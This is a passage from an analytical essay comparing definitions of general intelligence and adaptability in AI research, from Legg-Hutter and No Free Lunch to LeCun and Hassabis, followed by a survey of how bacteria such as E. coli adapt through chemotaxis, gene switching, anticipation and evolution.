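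Over trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order that Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that mostly repeats whichever action has produced the highest average reward. Three standard learning programs came next, in order of increasing sophistication, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. In shorter trials, scores fell because the agents had less time to learn. MC-AIXI also no longer ranked first, apparently because it learns slowly at the start.

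These results show that the measure ranks learners sensibly. They are weaker evidence that broad success generally depends on learning, because the twins guarantee that here. The choice of programming language also matters, because environments built on lists would count for more in a language that makes lists easy to describe. Legg and Veness tried only one language, with small variations, and the ranking held up.

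Legg and Hutter don't always separate breadth from adaptability in their prose, so their formula is a purer example of the consequence view than the text around it. They call flexibility "a defining characteristic" of intelligence, and observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Elsewhere they describe intelligence as the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. These passages help explain why Chen discusses their definition under the heading of "environmental adaptation".

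### Breadth up to a level of difficulty

Υ is a single number, so two agents can get the same score in different ways. One might do fairly well in almost all environments and the other very well in a handful of simple ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish such cases by plotting an agent's success against task difficulty. They define capability as the area under the curve and generality as the reciprocal of the curve's spread.

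The formula for spread compares an agent with a perfectly general one, whose successes have an average difficulty of half its capability. For any other agent the average is higher, because it fails at some easier tasks while succeeding at some harder ones.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescaled generality to run from −1 to +1 so that they could compare different tests. An agent at +1 solves everything up to some difficulty, one at 0 does equally well at every difficulty, and one at −1 solves only the hardest tasks. They then examined how strongly generality correlated with capability in several groups.

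| Who or what they tested | Task | Correlation of capability with generality |
|---|---|---|
| 496 people | 23 mazes | 0.03 |
| 48 people | Continuing series of letters | 0.36 |
| People, macaques and six kinds of neural network | Recognizing distorted pictures | 0.92 |
| 419 classification programs | Sorting iris flowers into species | Negative on one scale of difficulty |

In the mazes, how capable participants were was almost unrelated to how general they were. About 13% of participants scored below zero for generality, meaning that they tended to fail the easier mazes. Some may have used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as always heading for the nearest target.

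The picture test gave the opposite result. Each participant saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People were both the most capable and the most general. People and macaques did well on all of the easiest pictures, but none of the networks did. The researchers warn that the test's narrow range of difficulties may have produced the high correlation by itself.

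They also reanalysed an experiment in which ten rats had to tell a new scent from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 scents in a session. They measured difficulty by the number of scents to remember. Most of the rats scored low on generality because their success hardly depended on this number. That could mean that the rats were erratic, but it could equally mean that the number of scents isn't what makes the task hard for a rat, in which case the scores aren't a good measure of generality.

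None of these results shows that adaptability follows from breadth, because the tests only measured abilities the agents already had. The researchers think the measure could also apply to learning, but they leave this for future work. The tasks would be things to learn, and their difficulty would depend on how much help the learner gets and what it has to know first. For example, an animal can't learn to find food until it can recognize food.

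They offer a reason for breadth to evolve that doesn't involve adaptability. If three tasks are equally common and equally rewarding, an animal with a small brain does better to master the two easy ones than to devote all its capacity to the hard one.

### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also describe generality as breadth. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they suggest that one intelligence is more general than another if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. Predicting means working out what will happen, and steering means bringing about the outcome one wants. Deep Blue could steer a game of chess but couldn't drive to the shop for milk, or even play checkers.

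They mention Legg and Hutter's formula, but they don't think anyone has a mature theory of generality yet, and they don't claim to know how to quantify environments and challenges well enough to define generality formally. They also give a rule of thumb that belongs with the rival view, which is to judge how general something is by how much it learns, not by how much it knows. Our ancestors never had to build a moon rocket, so evolution can't have put the knowledge in our genes, and people must owe this part of their range to learning.

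This is good evidence about how humans came to be broad, but it doesn't show that breadth consists in learning. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples suggests why. Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map, so she can get anywhere in town, though Alice may be quicker on her three routes.

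If the town has 50 places worth visiting, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible journeys between them, and Beth's map covers them all. Once she has learned the map, she can make a journey she has never made before without learning anything more. Her advantage over Alice comes from the kind of knowledge she has. She would need to adapt only if the map became wrong, for instance because the council closed a bridge.

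They also compare Deep Blue with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and point out that variants of the methods behind AlphaGo did extremely well at chess and Atari video games. But only the training method has this breadth. After training a network to play Go, developers have to train another one to play chess. Anyone who calls "AlphaGo" general therefore has to specify whether they mean the training method or the trained network.

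### Testing for generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose testing AI systems for generality instead of intelligence. One of their reasons is practical. They compared several language models' scores on ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles, with the models' standing on LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. The models that did better on the puzzles were not reliably the ones people preferred.

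Their main argument is that tests of intelligence depend on three assumptions, of which only one is necessary. The necessary one is that a good system should do well at many tasks. The other two are that some fixed set of tasks can stand for intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its success. They define the generality of a model M as its average performance over the tasks it may face:

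E_G(M) = the expected value of f_M(t), for tasks t drawn from an environment Q

where f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1. Like the Legg-Hutter formula, this contains breadth and success but nothing about change in the system.

To show that the first assumption can stand alone, they imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains her robot on all three sports, and it plays all three. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and his robot fails at polo. A third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all the sports and can't find one that fits them.

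The story illustrates how one can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden essence of intelligence. But its outcomes are stipulated, and the successful robot had practised polo while the second had not. Somebody who thinks adaptability matters would want to know how the successful robot performs when the engineers hand it a tennis racket. An average over three sports doesn't measure that unless tennis was among the tasks in Q.

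Dhar and colleagues also show that averaging over n independently chosen tasks reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks give roughly a tenth of the error of one. This is a good reason to use many tasks, but the guarantee covers new tasks only if they come from the same environment Q as the tasks already tested.

A simple average has the drawback that two systems can share it even if one fails only at hard tasks and the other only at trivial ones. For this reason the paper then adopts the reciprocal of spread as a direct measure of generality, and credits Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But its formula for spread is a different one:

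S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. This can't be zero for any system that solves a range of difficulties. If one agent solves everything up to difficulty 5, its S is about 3.23 and its generality 0.31. If another solves everything only up to difficulty 2, its S is about 0.82 and its generality 1.22. The second agent comes out four times as general, although the first can do everything it can and more. The original formula, which treats both as perfectly general, is clearly better here.

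Dhar and colleagues anticipate the objection that a specialized system is good enough if it works. They reply that narrow systems are brittle, and that generality is a precondition for robustness where tasks drift over time. This is close to the consequence view, but robustness isn't quite adaptability. A system can survive a change in its tasks because it adjusts to the new ones, or because it could already do them. For example, a hotel receptionist who speaks six languages can easily switch from German guests to Italian ones without learning any new words.

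### Learned success and built-in success

All these measures face Wang's objection that a high score at one moment doesn't show whether a system can learn. Averaging over many tasks doesn't fix this, since engineers could have built in the answers to all of them.

Suppose half of a test uses labelled machines and half uses unlabelled ones. The table scores 100 on the first half and 10 on the second, an average of 55. A learner that ignores the labels and takes a long time to find the right lever might score 55 on both halves. Their averages are equal, so somebody who sees only the averages can't tell which of them learns.

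Separate scores for the two halves show which agent learns. Only an agent that responds to its rewards can expect more than 10 on the unlabelled machines, so the clumsy learner's 55 there must be due to learning. The objection therefore holds for averages but not for tests, because a tester can detect learning by including environments that look alike at the start and reporting the results on them separately.

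Psychologists use a similar method called dynamic testing. The tester gives feedback after each attempt, and the person has to use it on the next problem. Dynamic tests of people are expensive, and the tester's bias can affect the results, but a computer can give the test when the subject is a machine. Legg and Hutter consider it a merit that their measure is dynamic, which is another sign that they care about more than breadth.

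A stricter holder of the consequence view can also accept the objection. A duckling can swim without lessons and most children can't, but a child who has had lessons can swim too. If generality is breadth of success, built-in success counts as much as learned success, and a measure of generality need not separate the two. Keeping adaptability out of the definition also has the advantage that evidence can count for or against the claim that broad systems are adaptable, whereas on Bennett's definition the claim is true regardless of the evidence.

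The two sides disagree less than they seem to about system B, which scored 80 points on the day an engineer removed its ability to learn. If B can recognize all the test's tasks, it will go on scoring 80. But its Υ would probably fall immediately, because it could no longer use its rewards to tell apart environments that look alike at the start. Wang would conclude that B had lost all of its intelligence, while on Legg and Hutter's formula it would have lost only the part that depended on finding things out.

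## The view that adaptability and generality are separate

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on its success across every environment a computer could simulate. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, think no finite system could do well across such a range, and that humans certainly don't. In their February 2026 paper, they argue that people are adaptable without being general. They want AI researchers to give up generality as a goal and measure how fast a system learns instead.

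### Whether humans are general

Goldfeder and colleagues dispute two common reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a trip, catching a ball and following an argument. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that humans can specialize in almost anything, so that one person becomes a plumber and another a mathematician. They are more sympathetic to this reason because it makes learning the important thing, but they say humans learn well only within the range of tasks that mattered to their evolution.

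Chess is the main example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, so he shows how far people can adapt to the game. Yet computers play much better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer hard. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun explained this on a podcast in December 2025 by saying that good play requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people don't have enough speed or memory for it.

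This shows a limit on human capability, not on generality. Carlsen can play chess, walk, talk and drive, just as a person can run even though a cheetah is faster. If generality counted only the tasks at which humans match the best machine, chess would no longer count, and humans would become less general every time somebody built a better machine, even though they hadn't changed.

The paper also mentions echolocation, which is a better example because humans can barely do it. Some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, but no amount of practice would let them catch moths in the dark as bats do.

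LeCun thinks people overlook such limits because they can't imagine most of the problems they are unable to solve. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* describes a talk in which he said that people only think of problems they can imagine. For example, a panel of 20 switches has 2^20 settings, or about a million, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules for whether a lamp is on or off at each setting. A person can easily learn the rule "the lamp is on when switch 3 is up", but almost all the other rules have no pattern, and learning one would mean memorizing about a million separate answers.

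### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the No Free Lunch theorem to show that no system can be truly general. They summarize it as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem is more specific. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) considered methods of searching for the best of a finite set of options. Each method evaluates an option, then uses the values found so far to choose the next one. Wolpert and Macready proved that any two methods do equally well on average over every possible assignment of values to options, weighting each assignment equally.

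For example, suppose each of four boxes either contains a coin or is empty, which gives 16 possible arrangements. Someone who may open two boxes wants to find at least one coin. Whichever box she opens first is empty in 8 of the arrangements, and whichever she opens next is empty in 4 of those 8. Every method therefore finds a coin in 12 of the 16 arrangements, so a clever plan does no better than opening boxes at random.

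Now suppose there are always exactly two coins, always in neighbouring boxes. Only three arrangements are left. The choice of method now matters, because someone who opens box 2 first finds a coin in two of the three arrangements, while someone who starts with box 1 finds a coin in only one.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all methods perform equally on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the options in any problem always produces a problem in the set. The neighbouring coins fail this condition because a shuffle can separate them. The 16 arrangements can form 65,535 non-empty sets, and only 31 of those meet the condition. Igel and Toussaint argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet it either, because similar options usually have similar values. Moving a market stall by one metre, for instance, rarely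 changes its sales much.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains that the theorems are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely. He also warns that knowing some problems are likelier than others isn't enough. The searcher has to know that the coins are next to each other, not just that there is some pattern, to see why she should start with box 2.

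A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the theorem's assumption with the colour of the sky. If every possible sequence of colours were equally likely, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue, and nobody could learn anything from experience.

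The theorem is a poor reason to prefer adaptability to generality, because if all problems were equally likely, adapting would be as useless as everything else. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring a system to adapt only to useful tasks, but a theorist who equates generality with breadth can restrict the tasks in the same way.

### The cost of doing many things

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy E equally among n tasks, each task gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. This argument is separate from the No Free Lunch theorem, though they present it as a restatement of the theorem. Wolpert and Macready count only how many options a method tries and leave out computing time.

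The argument works if every task has to be learned separately. Someone with 1,000 hours to practise can give 100 hours to each of ten unrelated skills, or one hour to each of a thousand. But learning to read helps with law, cookery and chess. The paper acknowledges that training on several tasks can help when they share some structure, but also that tasks can interfere with one another. So how much skill at each task someone gives up by learning more tasks depends on how much real tasks have in common.

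Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real datasets from many fields have quite a lot in common. These datasets can be compressed far more than random data, which means that they contain simple patterns. The researchers also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks fitted the correct answers more readily than random ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single learner can solve a wide range of problems if it can represent many patterns but prefers simple ones.

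A problem can be simple to describe and still hard to solve, though. If one box in 1,000 contains a coin and each is equally likely to be the one, every method needs 500.5 tries on average. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives simple problems more weight, much as Legg and Hutter's formula does. Some search methods then do better than others, but the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of options, partly because simple problems can be this hard. Everitt and his co-authors add that the constant of proportionality may be tiny, so some methods may still be far better than others in practice.

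Specialists can still be better than generalists at their own jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the ecological finding that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the best combination for any one of them. They also point to AlphaFold, a program that made great progress in predicting protein shapes because its designers built it for that task. These are good reasons to expect breadth to reduce performance on individual tasks, but they don't show that breadth is impossible.

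### General or universal

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly to LeCun's podcast. According to The Decoder, he said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". He accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the problems it is learning. But he argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In this respect, he considers human brains and today's large AI models to be approximations of Turing machines, which are idealized computers that can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

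Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in all computable environments. General intelligence, as they understand Hassabis, would mean adapting to any computable task given enough resources. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

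They are right that unlimited resources make the standard too easy to meet. With enough paper and patience, a clerk could carry out any computer program by hand without knowing what it was for, and a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could run any program too. That ability wouldn't make either of them generally intelligent, because following a procedure is much easier than discovering one. Counting how many possible problems a system can handle doesn't help either. Every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of them, so a person would count as no more general than a thermostat.

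Hassabis's better argument is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that humans adapt well only to tasks evolution prepared them for. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that the inventors used older abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning. But if evolution prepared people for everything they can do with those abilities, the range of tasks is very broad, and the disagreement is mostly about whether to call it "general".

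### Learning speed and the return of breadth

Goldfeder and colleagues classify definitions of artificial general intelligence into eight categories along two axes. The first is whether a system must already be able to *do* the tasks or only be able to *learn* them. The second is which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

They also set three requirements for a useful definition, which rule out most of the combinations. It must be feasible, which excludes the ability to do literally anything. It must be consistent, so a definition that covers only some tasks may not use the word "general". And it must be possible to assess, which they think is a problem for definitions based on doing, because the list of tasks to test is endless. They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can learn anything important.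 They define it as "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks outside the human range.

The consistency requirement is stricter than the ordinary use of the word "general". A general store, for example, doesn't sell everything. If generality is a matter of degree, a definition can leave out some tasks and still describe something very general.

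It also isn't clear that learning is easier to assess than performance. SAI's official measure is how fast a system learns new tasks, but a tester still has to choose the tasks, and the list of things to learn is as endless as the list of things to do. If a good sample of tasks is enough for measuring speed, it should be enough for measuring performance. The tester also has to decide how well a system must do a task to count as having learned it. One student might reach passable French in a month and never improve, while another takes a year and becomes fluent.

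The paper's introduction says that adaptability includes both the time a system takes to learn a task and the range of tasks it can learn. Speed alone wouldn't be enough. Suppose machine P masters chess in an hour but can't learn anything else, while machine Q can learn any of 500 useful jobs but takes a month over each. P learns faster, but Q is much closer to SAI, which has to be able to learn any task humans can do.

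Adaptability therefore still includes breadth, because an SAI could learn a wider range of things than a human can, which is generality in the potential sense. The paper actually separates the breadth of what a system can learn from the breadth of what it can already do. This is close to Chollet's view, and Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is most similar to his, although they object to his use of the word "general" and to measuring progress against humans. They also don't define which tasks are useful, and the range depends on that.

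The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. This can be good advice about finished systems even if one learner produced both. A medical school can train both surgeons and psychiatrists, even though its psychiatrists shouldn't perform surgery. Similarly, some large AI models send each question to a specialized part of the network. The paper treats this as evidence for specialization, but someone interested in breadth would point out that the whole model answers all the questions.

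The human case shows at most that adaptability doesn't guarantee generality. Bacteria may be a less disputed example of adaptability without generality. Showing that the two properties are separate would also require an example of a general system that can't adapt, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't offer one.

### Adaptivity as freedom from tuning

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a monograph that Boris Kriuk published in May 2026, also distinguishes adaptivity from generality. Kriuk places adaptive systems one stage below general ones, which go further by forming their own goals. But he defines "adaptive" differently, calling a system adaptive to the extent that it needs no "human-specified tunable hyperparameters" and still performs competitively on a diverse range of tasks. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose for a system, such as how much it changes after each mistake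 during training.

By Kriuk's definition, a robot that could learn any job in an afternoon, but only after an engineer had adjusted one dial, would not be fully adaptive, while a slower robot that needed no adjustment might be. Kriuk accepts that no fully adaptive system exists yet. His definition mainly measures how much a system depends on its engineers, but it also requires good performance on diverse tasks, so it too includes some breadth.

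## How bacteria adapt, and to how much

Bacteria adapt in several ways that have little in common. A swimming cell adjusts its sensors within seconds. A population may take years to evolve the ability to use a new food, and in that case the lineage adapts rather than any individual cell. Most of the evidence comes from *Escherichia coli*, a rod-shaped gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long.

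### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles", which leaves it pointing in a random new direction. When there is nothing to swim towards, runs last about 1 second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second, according to *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis* (Tovazzi, Muñoz-Gil and Caraglio, 2025).

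The cell can't steer and can only change how often it tumbles. It tumbles less when the concentration of an attractive chemical has been rising, so runs towards the source last longer, and over many runs the cell drifts closer to it. A blindfolded person could find a kitchen in the same way, by walking on while the smell of food gets stronger and turning at random when it fades. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis.

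To swim toward food, a bacterium must compare the current concentration of nutrients with the recent one. If its sensor responded only to the current concentration, the sensor would stay at its maximum in a rich broth, and the cell would keep swimming without tumbling, whichever way it was heading.

Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme, CheA, which activates a messenger protein that acts on the motors to make the cell tumble. An attractant that binds to the receptors makes CheA less active almost at once, so the cell tumbles less. A slower process then cancels the effect. One enzyme, CheR, attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and another, CheB, removes the tags from active receptors. When an attractant has made the receptors less active, CheB removes fewer tags, but CheR keeps adding them as before. The tags build up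 until the cell tumbles as often as it did at first, even though the attractant is still there. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) describes these tags as a molecular memory that effectively compares past and present inputs.

In work on chemotaxis, "adaptation" usually means just this return to baseline. It leaves the cell ready to respond to the next change.

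### Why activity returns to baseline

The simplest equation for the process is

dm/dt = k(A₀ − A)

where m is the amount of methylation, A is the receptors' activity, A₀ is the activity's set point and k is a positive constant. Methylation changes in proportion to the gap between activity and its set point. The concentration of attractant affects A, but it doesn't appear in the equation separately. At any steady concentration, therefore, methylation can stop changing only when A = A₀. Engineers call this integral feedback, because m keeps a running total of all the past gaps:

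m(t) = m(0) + k ∫ (A₀ − A) dt

Suppose the set point is 5, an attractant lowers activity to 2, and each unit of methylation raises activity by one unit. If the gap between activity and the set point halves every second, activity goes from 2 to 3.5, then 4.25, then about 4.6, and so on towards 5. By the end, the receptors carry three more units of methylation than before. If the attractant then vanishes, activity jumps to 8, and the same process brings it back down towards 5.

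Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, explained how two enzymes could produce a set point. In the simplest version of their mechanism, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate V_R, and CheB removes them at a rate that depends only on activity:

dm/dt = V_R − V_B × A/(K + A)

V_B is the fastest rate at which CheB can work, and K is the activity at which it works at half that rate. Methylation is steady when the two rates are equal, which gives

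A₀ = K × V_R/(V_B − V_R)

as long as V_R is smaller than V_B. Near this point, the equation behaves much like the simpler one above. With K = 10, V_R = 1 and V_B = 3, the set point is 5. If the cell happens to make twice as much CheR, V_R becomes 2 and the set point becomes 20. That cell tumbles more often, but it still returns to its own baseline after a disturbance.

Earlier models returned perfectly to baseline only if the quantity of each protein was exactly right. Barkai and Leibler took a computer model that returned to baseline perfectly and randomly changed all its parameters by a factor of two. More than 80% of the altered models still came within 15% of a perfect return, although the time they took varied widely.

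Alon, Surette and colleagues tested the idea on living *E. coli* in 1999 by varying the amounts of the chemotaxis proteins. This greatly changed the cells' resting behaviour and recovery time, but not how precisely they returned to baseline. In 2000, Yi, Huang and colleagues showed mathematically that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback (*Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*). They argued that any system that returns to baseline so reliably must have some form of it.

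All of this is regulation. Experience changes m but not the rule or the set point, so in these models a cell does not get better at climbing gradients with practice.

### A wide range of concentrations

Tovazzi and colleagues estimate that *E. coli* can distinguish concentrations over about five orders of magnitude, starting from roughly three molecules in a cell-sized volume. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that the response depends on relative changes, so a rise from 10 to 20 units has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 200.

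The reason is visible in a formula that *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* gives for one attractant. At concentrations well above 18 micromolar and well below about 3,000, activity is approximately

A = F(u × e^(−γm))

where u is the concentration, γ is a constant and F is a fixed function. If u doubles, an increase in m of (ln 2)/γ exactly cancels the change. The same increase is enough whether u started at 50 or at 500.

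Each receptor has only four or five places for methyl groups, though, and these fill up. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, measured the return to baseline for several attractants and found that it became less complete as the stimulus got stronger. Above about 0.1 millimolar, *E. coli* has trouble following gradients of the amino acids serine and cysteine. Those concentrations also slow its growth, so the failure may help keep cells away from a harmful dose.

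An exact return to baseline isn't always best, even at harmless concentrations. In *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races*, Wong-Ng, Melbinger and colleagues (2016) measured bacteria's average run times in different concentrations of two amino acids. In aspartate the run time stayed the same over more than a thousandfold range, but in serine it roughly doubled between 1 micromolar and 3 millimolar. When bacteria from one population swam up equally steep gradients of each, they advanced faster in serine. Adding a constant background of serine to the aspartate gradient disrupted the return to baseline and made the bacteria advance faster there too. Adaptability requires doing better, which is not the same as returning precisely to baseline.

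The return time also depends on the stimulus, ranging from a few seconds after a small change to around ten minutes for 1 millimolar of aspartate.

In chemotaxis, bacteria respond to a wide range of concentrations but to relatively few kinds of chemical. Neumann and colleagues studied eight attractants, which cells detect through four types of receptor. A cell can't follow a gradient of a substance, however steep, if none of its receptors respond to that substance.

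### Switching between sugars

*E. coli* can also change what it eats. If it has both glucose and lactose, it generally uses up the glucose first. Growth then pauses, often for half an hour or more, while the cells make the proteins they need to use lactose.

The cell always has the genes for those proteins, but a protein called a repressor normally sits on the DNA in front of them and blocks their use. When lactose gets into the cell, an enzyme converts a little of it into a molecule that makes the repressor come off. The cell then makes a pump that brings in more lactose and an enzyme that splits it. Glucose keeps this system mostly shut down even when lactose is present, which saves the cell from making proteins it doesn't need.

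Other bacteria have similar switches. *The Less Expensive Choice* (Pessione, 2021) describes one in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which has two molecules for collecting iron. It normally makes the one that takes six genes. It makes the more effective one, which takes 14 genes, only when iron is extremely scarce.

Switches like these let a cell live in quite different conditions, but only those for which it already has the genes. The switch itself can evolve. When researchers grew *E. coli* for 2,000 generations in several mixtures of glucose and lactose, mutations appeared in the repressor and in the DNA it binds to, and these gave the bacteria an advantage wherever there was lactose.

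### Preparing for a change before it comes

Some bacteria respond to conditions that haven't arrived yet. When *E. coli* enters an animal's mouth, the temperature rises to 37°C at once, but oxygen runs low only later, in the gut. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, reasoned that cells could use the warmth as a warning of low oxygen. If they did, warming alone should produce part of the low-oxygen response, even when oxygen is plentiful.

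The researchers grew *E. coli* in vessels where they could control temperature and oxygen separately. They warmed some cultures from 25°C to 37°C, cut the oxygen in others to zero, and measured changes in gene activity across the whole genome. The two responses had a moderate correlation of 0.39, which means that one accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other, so they overlap but are far from identical. Warming also turned down many of the genes for respiration with oxygen. The response to low oxygen was much less correlated with the responses to salt-like stress (0.11) and ultraviolet light (−0.06).

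*A Shift to Human Body Temperature (37°C) Rapidly Reprograms Multiple Adaptive Responses* tracked how *E. coli* responded to warming over time. Warming altered the activity of about 8% of the bacterium's genes, some within 30 minutes. Four hours later the cells were moving back towards using oxygen, apparently because they were now responding to their actual conditions.

*Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar link between two sugars. Bacteria passing through the gut encounter lactose first and maltose further down. According to National Geographic's *Microcosm Week*, lactose also prepared the cells for maltose, but maltose did not prepare them for lactose. Mitchell and colleagues found that exposure to the earlier stimulus improved the microbes' fitness when the later one arrived, and they found the same kind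 of anticipation in yeast, a fungus.

This resembles Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate when they heard a bell. But each dog had to learn the link from experience, whereas an *E. coli* cell raised in a flask has its link without ever having been inside an animal. Yitzhak Pilpel, one of Mitchell's co-authors, said in a press release on the science news service idw that in microbes "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning".

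Changes in the link over generations support this. After 500 generations with lactose but no maltose to follow it, *E. coli* had lost the response. Baliga Lab's *Adaptive Prediction* notes that the link between warmth and low oxygen also disappears within a few hundred generations in an environment where the two no longer go together. New links can evolve about as fast. In another experiment, *E. coli* spent about 850 generations in alternating doses of the sugar rhamnose and the weedkiller paraquat, and by the end, exposure to the sugar helped the bacteria cope with the weedkiller.

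Tagkopoulos and colleagues also simulated how evolution could build such a link. Their simulated cells got food shortly after either of two signals, but not when both came together. The cells' chemical networks changed only through random mutation, and cells that collected enough energy multiplied. The population eventually produced cells that were ready for food at the right times, without any cell having to learn. The best network had 31 connections, of which only 11 were essential.

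Some bacteria instead anticipate changes by keeping time. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes cyanobacteria that photosynthesize by day and start making the enzyme for capturing nitrogen just before dark. Oxygen from photosynthesis would interfere with that enzyme, so the cells have to do the two jobs at different times.

It isn't clear how common anticipation is. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* looked for it among seven carbon sources and counted only two earlier studies that had found it in *E. coli*. Every link described here depends on a sequence of events that the lineage has encountered many times.

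### What lineages can evolve

Evolution can also give bacteria abilities that none of their ancestors had. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical cells. His laboratory has moved a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid every day, which allows between six and seven generations a day. The liquid contains a little glucose and a lot of citrate, a chemical that *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present.

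After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, one of the twelve populations began to eat the citrate. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but they used it only when there was no oxygen. A copying error had placed an extra copy of the gene next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on when there is oxygen.

Lenski's team had kept frozen samples, so they could restart the population from different points in its history. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported that citrate use evolved again only in bacteria descended from samples frozen at generation 20,000 or later. They concluded that earlier mutations had made the final step more likely. But Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) obtained citrate-eaters in as few as 12 generations by growing *E. coli* with citrate and very little else to eat. The long wait in Lenski's experiment was therefore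 due as much to how the bacteria were grown each day as to the bacteria themselves.

Resistance to antibiotics can evolve within days. Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, built a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide. It had no antibiotic at either end, and the dose rose in bands towards the middle, where it was about a thousand times that of the weakest band. *E. coli* spread from the ends and stopped at the first band until a mutant appeared that could grow there. Its descendants filled the band and stopped at the next. Bacteria reached the middle in less than two weeks. The most resistant mutants were not always at the front, because less resistant ones had sometimes already taken the space and food ahead of them.

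Evolution can replace part of the machinery for chemotaxis. Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, deleted single chemotaxis genes from *E. coli*, then selected for bacteria that spread well through soft jelly over 30 rounds, which took several hundred generations. Bacteria without CheR, the enzyme that attaches methyl groups, hardly spread at first, but their descendants spread about half as far as normal bacteria. These descendants also drifted up chemical gradients without the usual short-term return to baseline. Each cell still inherited its strategy, although the strategy was new to the lineage.

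None of the lines recovered from losing a core part, such as CheA, or from losing both CheR and CheB. The bacteria that did improve generally grew more slowly than before.

Lineages also differ in how well they evolve. The Scientist's *Evolvability, observed* reports on a study of bacteria frozen at generations 500, 1,000 and 1,500 of Lenski's experiment. The strains that eventually took over at first grew less well than strains that later died out, but they had more room to improve. A lineage's adaptability can therefore evolve.

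### Genes from other cells

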